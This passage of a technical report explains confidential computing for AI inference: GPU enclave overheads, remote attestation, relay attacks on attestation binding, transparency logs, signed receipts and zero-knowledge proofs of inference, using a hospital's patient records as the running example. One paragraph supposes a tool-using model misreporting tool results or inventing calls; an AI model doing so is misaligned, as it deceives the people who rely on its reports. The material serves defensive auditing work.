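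On the B200, latency depended heavily on the software. With standard software and 64 simultaneous requests, protection increased the average time to first token from 259 to 409 milliseconds and the time for each later token from 5.5 to 8.3 milliseconds.

Schambach and colleagues measured an even larger effect on an H200 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The throughput overhead was 63% for one request at a time and 35% for 64 at a time. Their latency figures suggest that they also divided by the protected speed. If so, throughput was about 39% and 26% lower than without protection. Checking the attestation of both the virtual machine and the GPU took about 1.2 seconds, and this normally happens at start-up, not for each request.

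### Why Nvidia's figure is higher

Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that the company's protected GPUs reach "up to 98%" of their unprotected performance. Nvidia tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model, on Blackwell B300 hardware with 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and two prompt lengths. Protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%. Only two of the fourteen combinations reached 98%, and the average loss was just under 4%, so 96% would be a better summary of Nvidia's results.

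That is close to what Asad and Grunseid found on a large model with adapted software, and Nvidia had also patched the software for its test. The much larger losses elsewhere seem to come mostly from software not adapted for confidential mode, at least on the B200, where Asad and Grunseid traced the causes. Wang and colleagues did not measure what took the extra time on the H100.

One cause is that starting work on the GPU takes longer with protection. To produce each token, the processor may start nearly 200 small GPU programs, called kernels. Each start took 3.5 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, because the protected command has to cross the encrypted channel. In a test with the widely used serving program vLLM, about 185 starts per step added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of kernels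 once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut the protected step from 6.4 to 2.6 milliseconds, which was 4% slower than without protection.

Copying tokens back from the GPU also slows confidential mode. Ordinarily, the serving software copies each new token to the processor while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the software has to wait for the copy to pass through the bounce buffer, which leaves the GPU idle. This explains the 39% loss in the table. Moving the copying to a separate worker thread fixes the problem. With this and other patches, a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200 lost less than 1% of its speed at one standard prompt and answer length. Over ten other length settings, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%.

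Software changes cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink. A reply on Nvidia's forum describes this encryption as running at or near the link's full speed, but Asad and Grunseid measured bandwidth losses of 11% to 18% for direct copies between GPUs, and small writes took about four times as long. The effect on a model depends on how much its GPUs communicate. In tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing a model, each GPU computes part of every layer, and the GPUs combine their results before continuing. Reading a long prompt sends a large amount of data over NVLink at once, while writing the answer sends only a little for each token, and most of that happens while the GPU is waiting for its own memory.

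This is bad for the hospital because a discharge letter has a long prompt and a short answer. At 300 tokens, the letter is closest to the 256-token case in the table, which lost 14%. A model that fits on one GPU avoids the problem because it has no NVLink traffic to encrypt. Using fewer GPUs also helps. With four B200s, the MiniMax model kept 94% of its eight-GPU throughput and lost half as much to protection.

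The provider can also divide the model differently, for example by giving each GPU complete "experts" (parts of the model that process only some tokens). In a test that did this and also handled each request's attention calculations separately, the loss in speed fell from 11% with 4,000-token prompts to 2% with 32,000-token prompts. With tensor parallelism, it rose from 9% to 14.5% over the same range. The two tests used different models, so the comparison is rough.

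Training involves constant communication between GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid report that the enclave slowed training by 10% to 13% on eight B200s. With 8-bit arithmetic the slowdown was 24%, because the calculations finished sooner and communication took up more of the total time.

Nvidia switched off an optional feature called symmetric memory in its unprotected baseline runs. If that feature speeds up ordinary servers but does not work in confidential mode, a provider that gives it up would lose somewhat more speed than Nvidia's table shows.

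### Loading the model and sending the prompt

A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on one B200, which has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory. Asad and Grunseid measured a plain transfer rate of 51.6 GB/s from the processor to the GPU. For encrypted transfers, they report about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another. Loading the weights from main memory would therefore take:

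- 140 ÷ 51.6 = 2.7 seconds without protection
- 140 ÷ 10 = 14 seconds with protection, at the faster rate
- 140 ÷ 3.5 = 40 seconds with protection, at the slower rate

If the weights have to come from a slow disk first, the disk sets the pace and encryption makes less difference.

A patient record of 3,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, makes a 12-kilobyte prompt. Small encrypted transfers are inefficient because each has a fixed set-up time. The measured rate was 0.13 GB/s for 4 kilobytes and 1.86 GB/s for 64 kilobytes, so both transfers took between 30 and 35 microseconds, and the prompt should take about as long. Encryption should therefore add no more than about 35 microseconds, which is too little for the hospital to notice.

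A provider that loads the model once and serves it for a week can ignore the extra 11 to 37 seconds. The delay matters much more to a provider that keeps many models and loads each one on request. If the GPU switches to another 70-billion-parameter model every five minutes, loading takes 0.9% of its time without protection and between 4.7% and 13% with it. A customer whose request triggers the switch also has to wait for the whole load. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues that tested model swapping directly and also found that unprotected GPUs swapped models faster and had higher throughput.

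The same slow link affects providers that move a conversation's stored intermediate results (the KV cache) out of GPU memory to make room for other users. The cache for a long conversation can take up gigabytes, and each move goes through the bounce buffer. Asad and Grunseid advise against doing this in confidential mode.

Large services have a related problem when they use one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate answers. The first group has to pass the cache to the second, usually by letting network cards read GPU memory directly. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data has to go through the processors at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the resulting slowdown, which leaves a gap in the evidence for the kind of system that a large AI company might run. Direct attachment of both the GPU and the network card should remove the detour.

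### Other accelerators

Nvidia's protection is by far the best documented, but many AI services run on other chips. At the end of 2026, the alternatives differ mainly in whom the customer must trust.

AMD processors with SEV-SNP can host a protected Nvidia GPU, but there is much less evidence that AMD's own GPUs offer a comparable mode. VentureBeat, comparing AMD's Helios rack with Nvidia's Vera Rubin, says Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component, while AMD emphasizes open standards for connecting GPUs. Those standards may make it easier to combine equipment from different manufacturers, but they do not by themselves prevent the host from accessing GPU memory.

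Google uses its own accelerators, called TPUs, in Private AI Compute, a private inference service announced in November 2025. The company says the TPUs work inside a protected environment called Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. Amazon's Trainium chips run in AWS servers that rely on the Nitro system for isolation, so customers have to trust AWS, as they do with Nitro Enclaves.

Nvidia usually doesn't run the data centres that use its GPUs, so a cloud operator that wanted to read the patient's record would have to defeat another company's hardware. When Google or AWS runs a model on its own chips in its own data centre, the hospital has to rely on a single company for both.

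## Remote attestation: proving which software is running

An enclave protects the patient's record only if the provider is using one and the program inside handles the record properly. The hospital cannot see from outside whether either is true. A dishonest provider could run the model on an ordinary server, or load a genuine enclave with a program that copies every prompt to disk.

Remote attestation shows that the enclave is genuine and identifies the program inside it. Somebody still has to examine that program and judge whether it should receive patient records.

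### From challenge to decision

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names to the parties involved. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. The **attester** is the machine that has to prove something, here the server with the enclave. The **relying party**, here the hospital, acts on the proof. The **verifier** examines the evidence for the relying party. It needs the chip manufacturer's certificates and a list of reference values, which usually comes from the approved software's publisher. One organisation can have several roles, so a hospital that examines the evidence itself is both verifier and relying party.

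A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The hospital's software generates a large random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the server as a challenge. It never uses the same nonce twice.
2. The software in the enclave asks the hardware for a report. It hands over the nonce and a hash of the enclave's public key.
3. The hardware adds the measurements it has recorded since launch, the firmware version and settings such as debug mode. It signs the result with a key rooted in the chip.
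4. The verifier follows the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root key and checks the signature. It then checks the nonce and the public key, compares the measurements with the reference values, and compares the settings with the hospital's policy.
5. The hospital's software decides whether to send the record.

Signing differs between manufacturers. On AMD servers, the Secure Processor signs the report. On Intel servers, TDX first produces a report that only software on the same machine can check, so an SGX enclave checks it and signs a version that outsiders can check. Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture, and neither the host nor the GPU's own firmware can read it.

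Remote attestation depends on keeping these keys secret. Anyone who extracts one can sign a report for software that never ran in an enclave, as researchers have done after physical attacks on servers. Birkholz and colleagues point out that if a manufacturer generates a key outside the chip and copies it in, it must also protect the equipment that made the key and the route the key took.

### Measuring a boot sequence

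A confidential virtual machine starts in stages. For example, its firmware starts the operating system's kernel, which then starts the program that serves the model. Each stage has to measure the next before starting it, because a malicious program that measured itself could supply the hash of an approved program.

The measurements go into a register that software cannot set to a value of its choice. Software can only extend it, according to this rule:

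new value = H(old value || H(component))

H is a hash function, and || joins two strings end to end. The rule comes from the trusted platform module, the older security chip that records what a computer loads at start-up. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement from the register, because the hash works in only one direction.

The rule can be followed by hand with a toy hash function that joins the two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the register starts at 00, and the hashes of the firmware, kernel and model server are 41, 17 and 90. Someone then changes one file in the kernel, which changes the kernel's hash to 18.

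| Component | Approved software | Changed kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 0041 → 41 | 0041 → 41 |
| Kernel | 4117 → 43 | 4118 → 44 |
| Model server | 4390 → 25 | 4490 → 28 |

The model server is the same in both columns, but the final value is 28 instead of the reference value, 25. The final value also depends on the loading order, so loading the approved model server before the approved kernel would give 74.

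The toy function is insecure because an attacker who has loaded the changed kernel could then load a model server whose hash is 87, which would bring the register back to 25. With SHA-384, the function that Intel TDX uses, nobody knows a practical way to find such a file.

The final value doesn't show which component changed, so the server usually also sends a log of everything it loaded, and the verifier repeats the calculation from that log. The log needs no protection of its own, because a false entry would lead to the wrong final value.

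According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, TDX has a separate register for the virtual machine's initial contents, such as its firmware. This register's value can't change after the launch ends. Four other registers start at zero and record software that loads afterwards. A program in the virtual machine extends one of these four by writing to it, according to Linux kernel documentation.

### What a measurement can leave out

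An attestation report covers only the software it was set up to measure, and AI services often load important software after launch. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes this problem on servers that run Kubernetes. The launch measurement covers the node, which is the virtual machine and its management software, but not the containers (packaged programs) that start later. Nodes running different containers could therefore have the same measurement, and so could two model servers on the same node, even if only one of them handles data safely.

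The service in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) avoids this by tying the hashes of the permitted containers, their startup commands and their attached storage to the virtual machine's attestation. Startup commands matter because a single option can switch on logging in an otherwise approved program. The attested container also includes the hashes of the expected model files, so any change to the list of approved weights changes the measurement.

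Some services are less strict. In *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar (2026) tested the attestation of Venice, a company that sells private inference. Venice's gateway ran in a genuine enclave, but on a development version of the underlying software. The gateway also built its code during start-up, using files cached from earlier runs. The hardware therefore had no hash of the exact program that received the prompts.

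Data that enters an enclave after the measurement can be as dangerous as unmeasured code, since a configuration file from the host can change how an approved program behaves. The first lesson in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, is "Never trust data outside your measurement." The company's audit of WhatsApp's AI service found 28 issues, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have bypassed the privacy guarantees. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed the problems the article describes.

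### Binding the report to the connection

Suppose the report contained the right measurements and the hospital's nonce, but no public key. An attacker who controlled a gateway between the hospital and the enclave could then read the record:

1. The hospital sends its nonce, and the attacker forwards it to the genuine enclave.
2. The enclave returns a valid report. The attacker forwards it to the hospital, together with the attacker's own public key.
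3. All the hospital's checks succeed, so it encrypts the record with the attacker's key.
4. The attacker decrypts the record, encrypts it again for the enclave, and passes the finished letter back.

The hospital receives a correct letter from the approved model and has no reason to suspect anything. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay.

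To prevent an attacker from substituting another key, the enclave generates its key pair in protected memory and has the hardware sign a hash of the public key as part of the report. TDX and SEV-SNP reports have a 64-byte field for this hash, and a common choice is H(nonce || public key). The hospital computes the same hash from its nonce and the public key that the server offers. If the attacker has substituted another key, the hashes differ, and editing the field to match makes the signature check fail. The attacker can still forward the enclave's real key, but cannot decrypt what the hospital encrypts with it.

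Bednar's software encrypts each prompt on the user's computer with a key from the enclave's TDX report, so Venice's network carries only ciphertext. The prompt then passes from the gateway's enclave to a router and on to a GPU server. At each step, the sending machine is supposed to check the next one's attestation and bind the connection to the key in that attestation. Bednar verified this chain as far as the second hop.

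Many services bind the attestation report to the long-lived private key behind their TLS certificate. Someone who steals that key can impersonate the service from an ordinary computer while fetching fresh reports from the real enclave. Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which instead binds the report to the temporary key that the server generates for each TLS connection. It holds back the client's outgoing data until the attestation check succeeds, and it needs no changes to existing applications. For 1-kilobyte requests, it took 57% to 66% less time than a design that runs one encrypted connection inside another. They tested it on a confidential virtual machine from Hygon, a Chinese chip maker, so the times may differ on AMD and Intel servers.

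A report also does not show who owns the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a family of protocols that combine attestation with TLS. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none stopped an attacker from silently diverting a client to a compromised machine. The affected systems include Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

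*TEE Anchor* (2026) is more optimistic about binding the server's certificate, apparently because it assumes that obtaining the necessary secrets requires a physical attack. It proposes an additional endorsement that a particular machine belongs to a particular organisation. Birkholz and colleagues had already warned that a manufacturer's endorsement is not enough when only certain devices should have access, such as when a company admits only its own laptops to its network. A hospital should likewise check that the enclave belongs to its provider, rather than accept any genuine chip running the approved software.

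### What a checker must reject

A genuine chip signs reports about unsafe configurations as well as safe ones, so the verifier has to check the report's contents even when the signature is valid.

A verifier should reject any enclave in debug mode, because the host may be able to read the enclave's memory. Intel's TDX report includes the virtual machine's debug settings, and AMD's report includes the launch policy, which shows whether the host is allowed to debug the virtual machine. Nvidia's GPUs need a similar check, and the verifier in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* checks that the GPU is in production confidential mode.

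Outdated firmware is harder to handle. Each report contains version numbers, which the verifier compares with the lowest version it considers safe. But firmware with a serious flaw might report a false version. AMD derives its usual signing key partly from the firmware version and records that version in the key's certificate, so a careful verifier checks that the report and the certificate give the same version. A strict minimum can shut out an honest provider that is still updating its servers. For patient records, a short interruption is probably better than sending data to firmware with a known vulnerability.

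Manufacturers revoke keys they no longer consider safe and publish lists of the affected certificates. The verifier needs a recent list. If the verifier continues the check when the download fails, an attacker who can block the download can keep using a revoked key.

Finally, the verifier has to reject stale reports. Without a nonce, a provider could save a report from an approved server and present it again after replacing the software. Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to nonces, signed timestamps and epoch identifiers. A signed timestamp works only if the enclave has a reliable clock, and many enclaves can read only the host's clock. An epoch identifier is a value that a central service sends to everyone at regular intervals. It lets many customers share one report, but a report stays acceptable for the whole interval.

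A newly signed report can contain old measurements. The hardware may have recorded them when the server started, weeks earlier. If an intruder has since taken over the model server through a software bug, the measurements will normally still match the expected values.

### Tying the processor and GPU together

The processor and GPU sign separate reports with separate keys. If the verifier checks each report separately, a provider could present one from a genuine confidential virtual machine on one server and one from a genuine protected GPU on another, then run the model on an unprotected GPU. Researchers who had subverted a processor's attestation have used a GPU attestation from a different computer in a similar way.

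Putting the same nonce in both reports proves that both are recent, but not that the two chips are connected. The software in the virtual machine makes that connection by checking the GPU's report before sending the GPU any data over their encrypted session. The processor's measurement has to cover this software, so that a hospital that approves the measurement also approves how the virtual machine chooses its GPU.

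*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* follows this design. The GPU check is part of the attested configuration, and the serving program vLLM starts only after the check succeeds. Users don't have to examine the GPU's evidence, so the client is simpler, but they depend on the checking code in the enclave.

Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service can also check the GPU report and the AMD or Intel measurements together against a file of known-good values. The customer still has to receive the evidence or a result based on it. *Is private inference real yet?*, a comparison of private AI services, found that the attestation from Chutes, which customers can reach through the reseller RedPill, exposed neither Nvidia's GPU result nor a hash of the container configuration. An outsider therefore could not tell which code or GPU was handling a prompt.

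### Releasing the data key and the weight key

Attestation can also control access to data that is already on the provider's servers. Suppose the hospital stores ten years of encrypted records with the provider so the model can look up a patient's history. The hospital keeps the data key in a program called a key broker, which gives the key only to an enclave that passes attestation. The model's owner can protect the model's weights the same way, with a separate key and broker.

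Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the procedure for weights:

1. An agent in the virtual machine contacts the broker and sends evidence from the processor and GPU.
2. The broker forwards the evidence to an attestation service, which checks it against reference values and the owner's policy. This service can pass parts of the evidence to Nvidia's or Intel's own verifier.
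3. If the checks succeed, the agent receives a token and uses it to request a particular key.
4. The broker sends the key securely into the virtual machine, which decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The data key can follow the same route. The broker should encrypt either key so that only the attested enclave can decrypt it. Otherwise, the relay described above would work here too, and the attacker would get the key to the whole archive instead of a single record.

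For the hospital's request to work, the same enclave has to satisfy both owners. The model's owner wants software that cannot export the weights, and the hospital wants software that cannot keep the records. Both have to approve the measurement, then approve the new one after an update. If the model's owner keeps the serving code secret, an auditor both accept could inspect it, but the hospital would then have to trust the auditor.

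When Confidential AI built key release for Kubernetes, it also had to give each program its own identity. All the programs on a node had the same launch measurement, so any of them could have requested another's key. Under the company's policy, a program with the wrong code or different start-up options can obtain the encrypted weights but not the key.

Owners also need a way to write down their conditions. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026) proposes the Weight Custody Manifest, a file that accompanies a model and lists the serving software that may receive its key. A change in a single measurement can change whether the software receives the key. The conditions must also cover software updates and expired permissions.

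Revoking access stops the broker from releasing a key in response to future requests, but it does not remove a key that is already in an enclave's memory. To end that enclave's access, the owner has to rely on the approved software to delete the key or on somebody to shut the machine down.

### Who runs the verifier

Checking evidence requires certificates, revocation lists, reference values and code for each manufacturer's report format. A draft specification in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* calls it unrealistic to expect every relying party to do this. Most relying parties leave the checking to a service, which then has a lot of power over the result.

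Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to use such a service. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a signed result and shows it to the hospital. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the same signed result can serve many customers, but each has to decide how old a result it will accept. In the background-check model, the hospital chooses the verifier and gets a result for the current connection, but it cannot check the server if the verifier is unavailable.

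| Who runs the verifier | Example | What the user has to trust, besides the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Intel Trust Authority; Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service | The maker's online service, and its willingness to reject its own faulty chips |
| Cloud company | Microsoft Azure Attestation | The cloud's signature and the software that produced it |
| Third party | A security company that works for the hospital | The company's competence and independence |
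| Client | Bednar's software for Venice | The client's code and the source of its reference values |

If the hospital uses the chip maker's verifier, it doesn't have to trust another company, because it already depends on the maker's hardware and root key. NEAR AI, an inference provider that uses Intel Trust Authority, explains that Intel runs this verifier inside its own SGX enclaves. Intel can also supply evidence that nobody had modified the service when it issued a particular result. This protects against tampering, but a flaw in Intel's chips could affect both the provider's server and the verifier.

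A cloud company's verifier is a weaker choice for a hospital that wants protection from that same company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* criticises Microsoft's service as a "proprietary black box" whose signature users have to accept in place of the hardware's own evidence. The article also says that a cloud's signature adds assurance that the enclave is in a guarded data centre and not in an attacker's laboratory. The chip's report contains no such information. In their own design, Rezabek and colleagues (2026) trust the cloud to protect the hardware physically and to issue correct certificates, but not to see the data. A hospital could similarly check the chip's report itself and use the cloud's certificate only as evidence of where the machine is.

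A client that checks the attestation evidence itself doesn't need an intermediary to do it. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes how a client can check the evidence before it sends a prompt, while outside auditors compare the same evidence with hashes of the public source code. Public logs can preserve the evidence and the hashes for later checks.

The reference value is then the weak point. If the hospital gets it from the provider and nobody has examined the code behind it, a match shows only that the provider is running the program it chose to run. The hospital also needs the source code, a reproducible build that produces the same measurement, and someone competent to review the code. The file format for exchanging reference values was still an IETF draft in early 2026.

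### Six systems with incomplete checks

*Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, an audit by Daniel Kang's research group, examined six systems that run AI inference in enclaves and found nine recurring classes of failure. Kang (2026) summarises the audit in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*. In the examples Kang gives, verification succeeded even though the evidence did not show that the service had performed the computation the user approved.

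The check can pass even when the wrong model is loaded, because the weights are usually separate from the program that serves them. For instance, a report may correctly identify vLLM without showing whether it has loaded the large model that the hospital pays for or a cheaper one. Putting the approved file hashes in the measured software fixes this only if that software also hashes the files it loads and stops when the hashes don't match.

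Checks also passed without covering the generation settings, which control things such as how randomly the model chooses its words and how long the answer may be. In a discharge letter, too much randomness could make a wrong dose more likely, and a low length limit could cut off the list of medicines. Launch measurements don't cover settings that arrive with each request. The enclave could sign every answer together with a hash of the request and the settings it used, which would let the hospital detect a change.

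Other checks passed without evidence that the processor and GPU were used for the same inference, so the provider could have combined reports from unrelated machines.

The audit counts kinds of failure and does not measure how often they affect real requests. Most of these failures look repairable because the verifier can demand the missing evidence. Kang also describes a problem that more evidence would not solve. An approved program could return the correct answer and still write the prompt to a log on the host. If the hospital's reference value came from that program, every check would still pass.

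## Auditable execution: records and proofs of what ran

A successful attestation gives the hospital a signed hash of the software in the enclave, but the hospital still needs to find out what that software does. It also needs to know whether other customers see the same hash, because a provider could run one program for them and another, which copies every prompt, for the hospital. The second program would also run in a genuine enclave and have a validly signed attestation.

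### From source code to a running enclave

Publishers can close this gap with a chain of public records:

1. The publisher releases the source code of the software in the enclave, including the operating system.
2. A reproducible build, which gives the same binary from the same source code every time, turns the code into a virtual machine image. Anyone can repeat the build and calculate the measurement that the hardware should report.
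3. The publisher signs a release statement that ties this measurement to a version number.
4. The publisher adds the statement to a transparency log, a public, append-only record in which outsiders can detect any later change or deletion.
5. Before sending a record, the hospital's software checks that the measurement in the attestation report belongs to a signed release and that the release is in the log.

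Most software does not build reproducibly without extra work. Two people who compile the same code often get different files, because the build tools write the time and folder name into the output or download the newest version of a library. Developers fix this by setting the clock to a constant date and specifying every library by its hash. On AMD processors, the launch measurement also depends on the number of virtual processor cores, so the publisher has to state the machine's configuration. Outsiders cannot rebuild components that a manufacturer supplies only as binaries, such as GPU firmware, so they have to rely on the manufacturer's signature.

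A matching build shows that the binary came from the published code, but somebody still has to read the code. Apple publishes the software images of its private cloud service for this purpose, and Miller reports that volunteers review the images of some smaller providers.

The signature in step 3 would not stop a provider from targeting one hospital, because the publisher could sign both the honest program and the special one. Step 4 makes such targeting much riskier. If the hospital's software accepts only logged releases, the publisher has to log the special program publicly.

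### Twenty hashes for a million entries

A **Merkle tree** lets the hospital's software find one entry without downloading the whole log. The tree is built by hashing the entries in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. The log's operator signs and publishes the root.

The toy hash function used earlier for boot measurements can show how this works. It joins two numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the log contains four releases whose hashes are 12, 35, 58 and 64.

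| Level | Left half | Right half |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | 12 and 35 | 58 and 64 |
| Pairs | 1235 → 71 | 5864 → 44 |
| Root | 7144 → 63 | |

To prove that the third release is in the log, the operator sends the hospital two numbers, 64 and 71. The hospital itself hashes the release statement and gets 58. It joins 58 and 64 to get 44, then joins 71 and 44 to get 63, which matches the published root. A release with the hash 59 would give 47 and then 66, so the check would fail.

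Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the level below it. A log with 1,048,576 (2^20) entries therefore has 20 levels below the root, and the proof needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A list of all the entries' hashes would take 34 megabytes. If the log doubles in size, the proof grows by only 32 bytes.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses such a tree for software that connects language models to outside tools. It gives an upper bound of N × 2^−κ on the chance of undetected tampering, where N is the number of entries and κ is the strength of the hash in bits. With a million entries and a strength of 128 bits, the bound is about 2^−108, so an attacker would have a better chance of exploiting a weakness elsewhere.

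### Why outsiders have to watch the log

An operator could publish a root, wait for the hospital to check it, and then drop an entry from the next version. A **consistency proof** exposes this. Suppose the log grows to eight entries and the four new ones combine to 25. The new root is the toy hash of 6325, which is 20. The operator sends the hospital 25, and the hospital joins it to the old root, 63, hashes the result, and also gets 20. The hospital then knows that the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order, without having seen them. When the old log's size is not a power of two, the proof needs a few more hashes, but a proof for a million entries still needs only about 20 hashes.

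The hospital cannot detect by itself that an operator is keeping two logs, one for the hospital and one for everyone else, because each log can be internally consistent. Somebody has to compare the roots that different people receive. One solution is to appoint witnesses, independent organisations that sign a new root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If the hospital requires signatures from three witnesses, an operator that wants to show it a separate log has to corrupt all three.

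Monitors download every new log entry, rebuild the release from its source code, and raise an alarm if the measurements differ or the code looks suspicious. Without them, a malicious release could go unnoticed for years, even in a correctly maintained log.

Even with good monitors, the log only helps people find a malicious release, and the patient's record may have been stolen by then. The hospital could refuse any release less than a week old, which would give monitors time to react. But it would then also wait a week for urgent security fixes.

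### Receipts for individual requests

A release log lists programs but does not record what they did for a particular patient. Suppose a discharge letter contained a wrong dose, and six months later the hospital wants to know which model version wrote it and with what settings. The provider may have an ordinary log file, but an administrator can edit it.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. It adds each new entry to a running hash, the same way the hardware extends a measurement register. If someone changes the entry for the dose, the final hash no longer matches the copy the hospital or a witness has kept. Checking one old entry against the latest hash means repeating every step since that entry, so large logs usually add a Merkle tree.

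The entry should tie together everything that determined the answer. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that does this with signed receipts. The client's request fixes the software container, the type of GPU, the driver version, the rule for choosing words and the random seed. After running the model, the operator signs a receipt containing the model's identifier and hashes of the request and output. The design makes execution deterministic, so anyone who repeats the request in the same environment should get the same bytes.

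Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. This objection is fair when the provider's ordinary server holds the signing key, but weaker when the key exists only inside an attested enclave, because the signature then comes from a program that outsiders can inspect.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) takes this approach for a public agency that uses a model to score grant applications. The enclave produces an attested bundle, which goes into an append-only log. An outsider can check that the attestation is genuine, that the enclave loaded the approved model, scoring rubric and prompt, and that nobody changed the output afterwards. The outsider can also check that the model evaluated the file the applicant submitted, and that a trusted authority's timestamp predates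 the dispute. None of these checks requires access to the model. A hospital could use the same checks for the letter with the wrong dose.

A model that uses tools, such as a search of the hospital's drug database, can also misreport what a tool returned. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for every call. If the model claims that a search found five results but the receipt records three, the mismatch is obvious. The complete list of receipts also exposes calls that the model invented or left out of its answer. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (2026) extends signed receipts to messages between AI agents and tests an offline verifier on 240 recorded executions, half of them matched controls.

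### Auditing a log without reading the record

A log that contained patients' records would expose the data it was meant to help protect. It can contain hashes instead, but medical data is easy to recover from a plain hash by guessing. If an entry covered only a date of birth and a positive or negative test result, a hundred years of birthdays would give about 73,000 possibilities, and a laptop could try them all in under a second. The hospital's software should therefore add a long random number, called a salt, to the record before hashing it. The hospital keeps the record and the salt, and shows both to an auditor only when there is a dispute.

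EigenAI's requests can include a Merkle root of the documents in the prompt, so a hospital could reveal the medication list and prove that it was part of the request while keeping the psychiatric notes private. The operator also publishes the request and output, but only in encrypted form. The timing and number of requests remain visible, which could reveal, for example, that a small clinic had an unusually busy night.

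The log contains only the events written to it. Sequence numbers reveal a missing entry, and a hospital that keeps its own receipts can check that each one is in the log. Neither measure detects a model server that copies a prompt to disk without logging it. Only a review of the code can rule that out, and the log can then show that the reviewed program handled the request.

A faithful log can also record bad data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computational integrity (the output came from running the program on the input) from data integrity (the program fetched its data from the stated source). Neither guarantees that the source was correct. If a nurse entered the wrong weight for a patient, the dose calculated from it would be wrong even though every hash matched.

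### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

Every method so far depends on a signature, usually the chip manufacturer's. A cryptographic proof of inference removes that dependence. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the model's weights W without revealing them. With each answer y, it supplies a proof that y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, r is the random seed and F is the model's computation. If the proof is **zero-knowledge**, it reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of that statement.

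This would catch many cost-cutting shortcuts. Song's examples include substituting a smaller model, rounding the weights more coarsely than advertised, skipping layers, returning a cached answer and cutting off the start of a long prompt. Cutting off the start could be dangerous if that part of the patient's record lists their allergies.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main ingredients. The provider first expresses the model as arithmetic on whole numbers, with lookup tables for functions such as exponentials. It commits to the intermediate values. Then it has to convince the checker that enormous sums, such as the entries of a matrix product, are correct. The usual tool is the **sumcheck protocol**. Suppose the provider claims that g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy sums to 9 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1.

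1. The provider adds up the cases for y but leaves x open, and sends the result, 7x + 1. The checker tries x = 0 and x = 1, gets 1 and 8, and confirms that they add up to 9.
2. The checker picks a random x, say 5, for which 7x + 1 is 36. The provider sends g(5, y), which is 10 + 16y. For y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 10 and 26, which add up to 36.
3. The checker picks a random y, say 3, for which 10 + 16y is 58. It computes g(5, 3) directly and also gets 58.

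A provider that claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so when the checker picks x from billions of possible values, the false line almost certainly gives a wrong number there. The provider would then have to prove that wrong number correct in the next step. A sum with 2ⁿ terms takes only n rounds, so the checker does little work even when the sum has billions of terms. In practice, the checker gets the final value from the commitment. The provider also derives the random choices by hashing its own earlier messages, so anyone can check the proof later.

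The problem is the amount of work the provider must do. Xia and colleagues point out that the proof has to account for every intermediate value in the model, and that GPUs are built for low-precision arithmetic, not the exact arithmetic that proofs need. The work required has nevertheless fallen quickly. The table includes zkLLM, a 2024 system, for comparison.

| System | Model | GPU | Tokens proved per second | Size of one proof |
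|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One A100 | 2.6 | Under 0.2 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 | 44 | 141 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | One H100 | 53 | 5 to 8 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion used per token | One H100 | 110 | 19 MB |

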